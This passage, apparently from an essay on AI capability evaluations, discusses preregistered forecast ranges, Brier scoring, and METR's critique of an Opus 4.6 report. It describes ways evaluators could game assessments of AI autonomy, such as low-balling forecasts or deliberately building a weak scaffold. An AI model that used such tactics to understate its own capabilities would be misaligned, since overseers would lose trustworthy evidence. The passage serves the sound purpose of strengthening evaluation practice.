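The evaluators can still depart from the ranges if they explain why. In the first case they could write, "We planned to treat six as reaching the threshold, but all six solutions used a flaw that real networks do not have." The reader can then judge the exception. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report suggests that overall judgements would benefit from this approach. METR criticised the report's relative lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and said that the main evidence that the model's autonomous abilities were limited was a small survey of Anthropic's employees. This reply to the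 objection is fairly strong, but evaluators who dislike explaining exceptions may choose ranges so vague that they never need to.

Evaluators can also fill in any form by rote. After a few releases, a team might copy "no surprises" and "elicitation was adequate" from the previous record. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this in their standard by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, not just how the developers made the test.

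Numbers help because readers can compare them across reports. They can easily see if a team gives 20% for every model and test, or reports no surprises when its forecasts were badly wrong. But someone has to check. The medical journals discussed earlier endorsed rules on reporting outcomes and still published trials that broke them.

Insincere forecasts are harder to deal with. A team that hopes for a low score has a reason to predict one, because a low result will then look normal and nobody will ask for further checks. The Brier rule does reward honesty. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

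p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q = p. If C believes 40% but writes 10%, C expects to score 0.33 instead of 0.24.

That penalty of 0.09 means little to someone whose bonus depends on the release. Scoring also rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't influence the outcome. An evaluator who predicts failure and builds the scaffold can improve the forecast's score by building it badly. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but replies that an auditable record makes lying riskier. The risk is small if the only evidence of a lie is what the evaluator privately believed, so scoring alone is a weak safeguard against lying. A developer that wanted people to trust its forecasts could use outside forecasters, have someone else build the scaffold, and tie neither group's pay to the release date.
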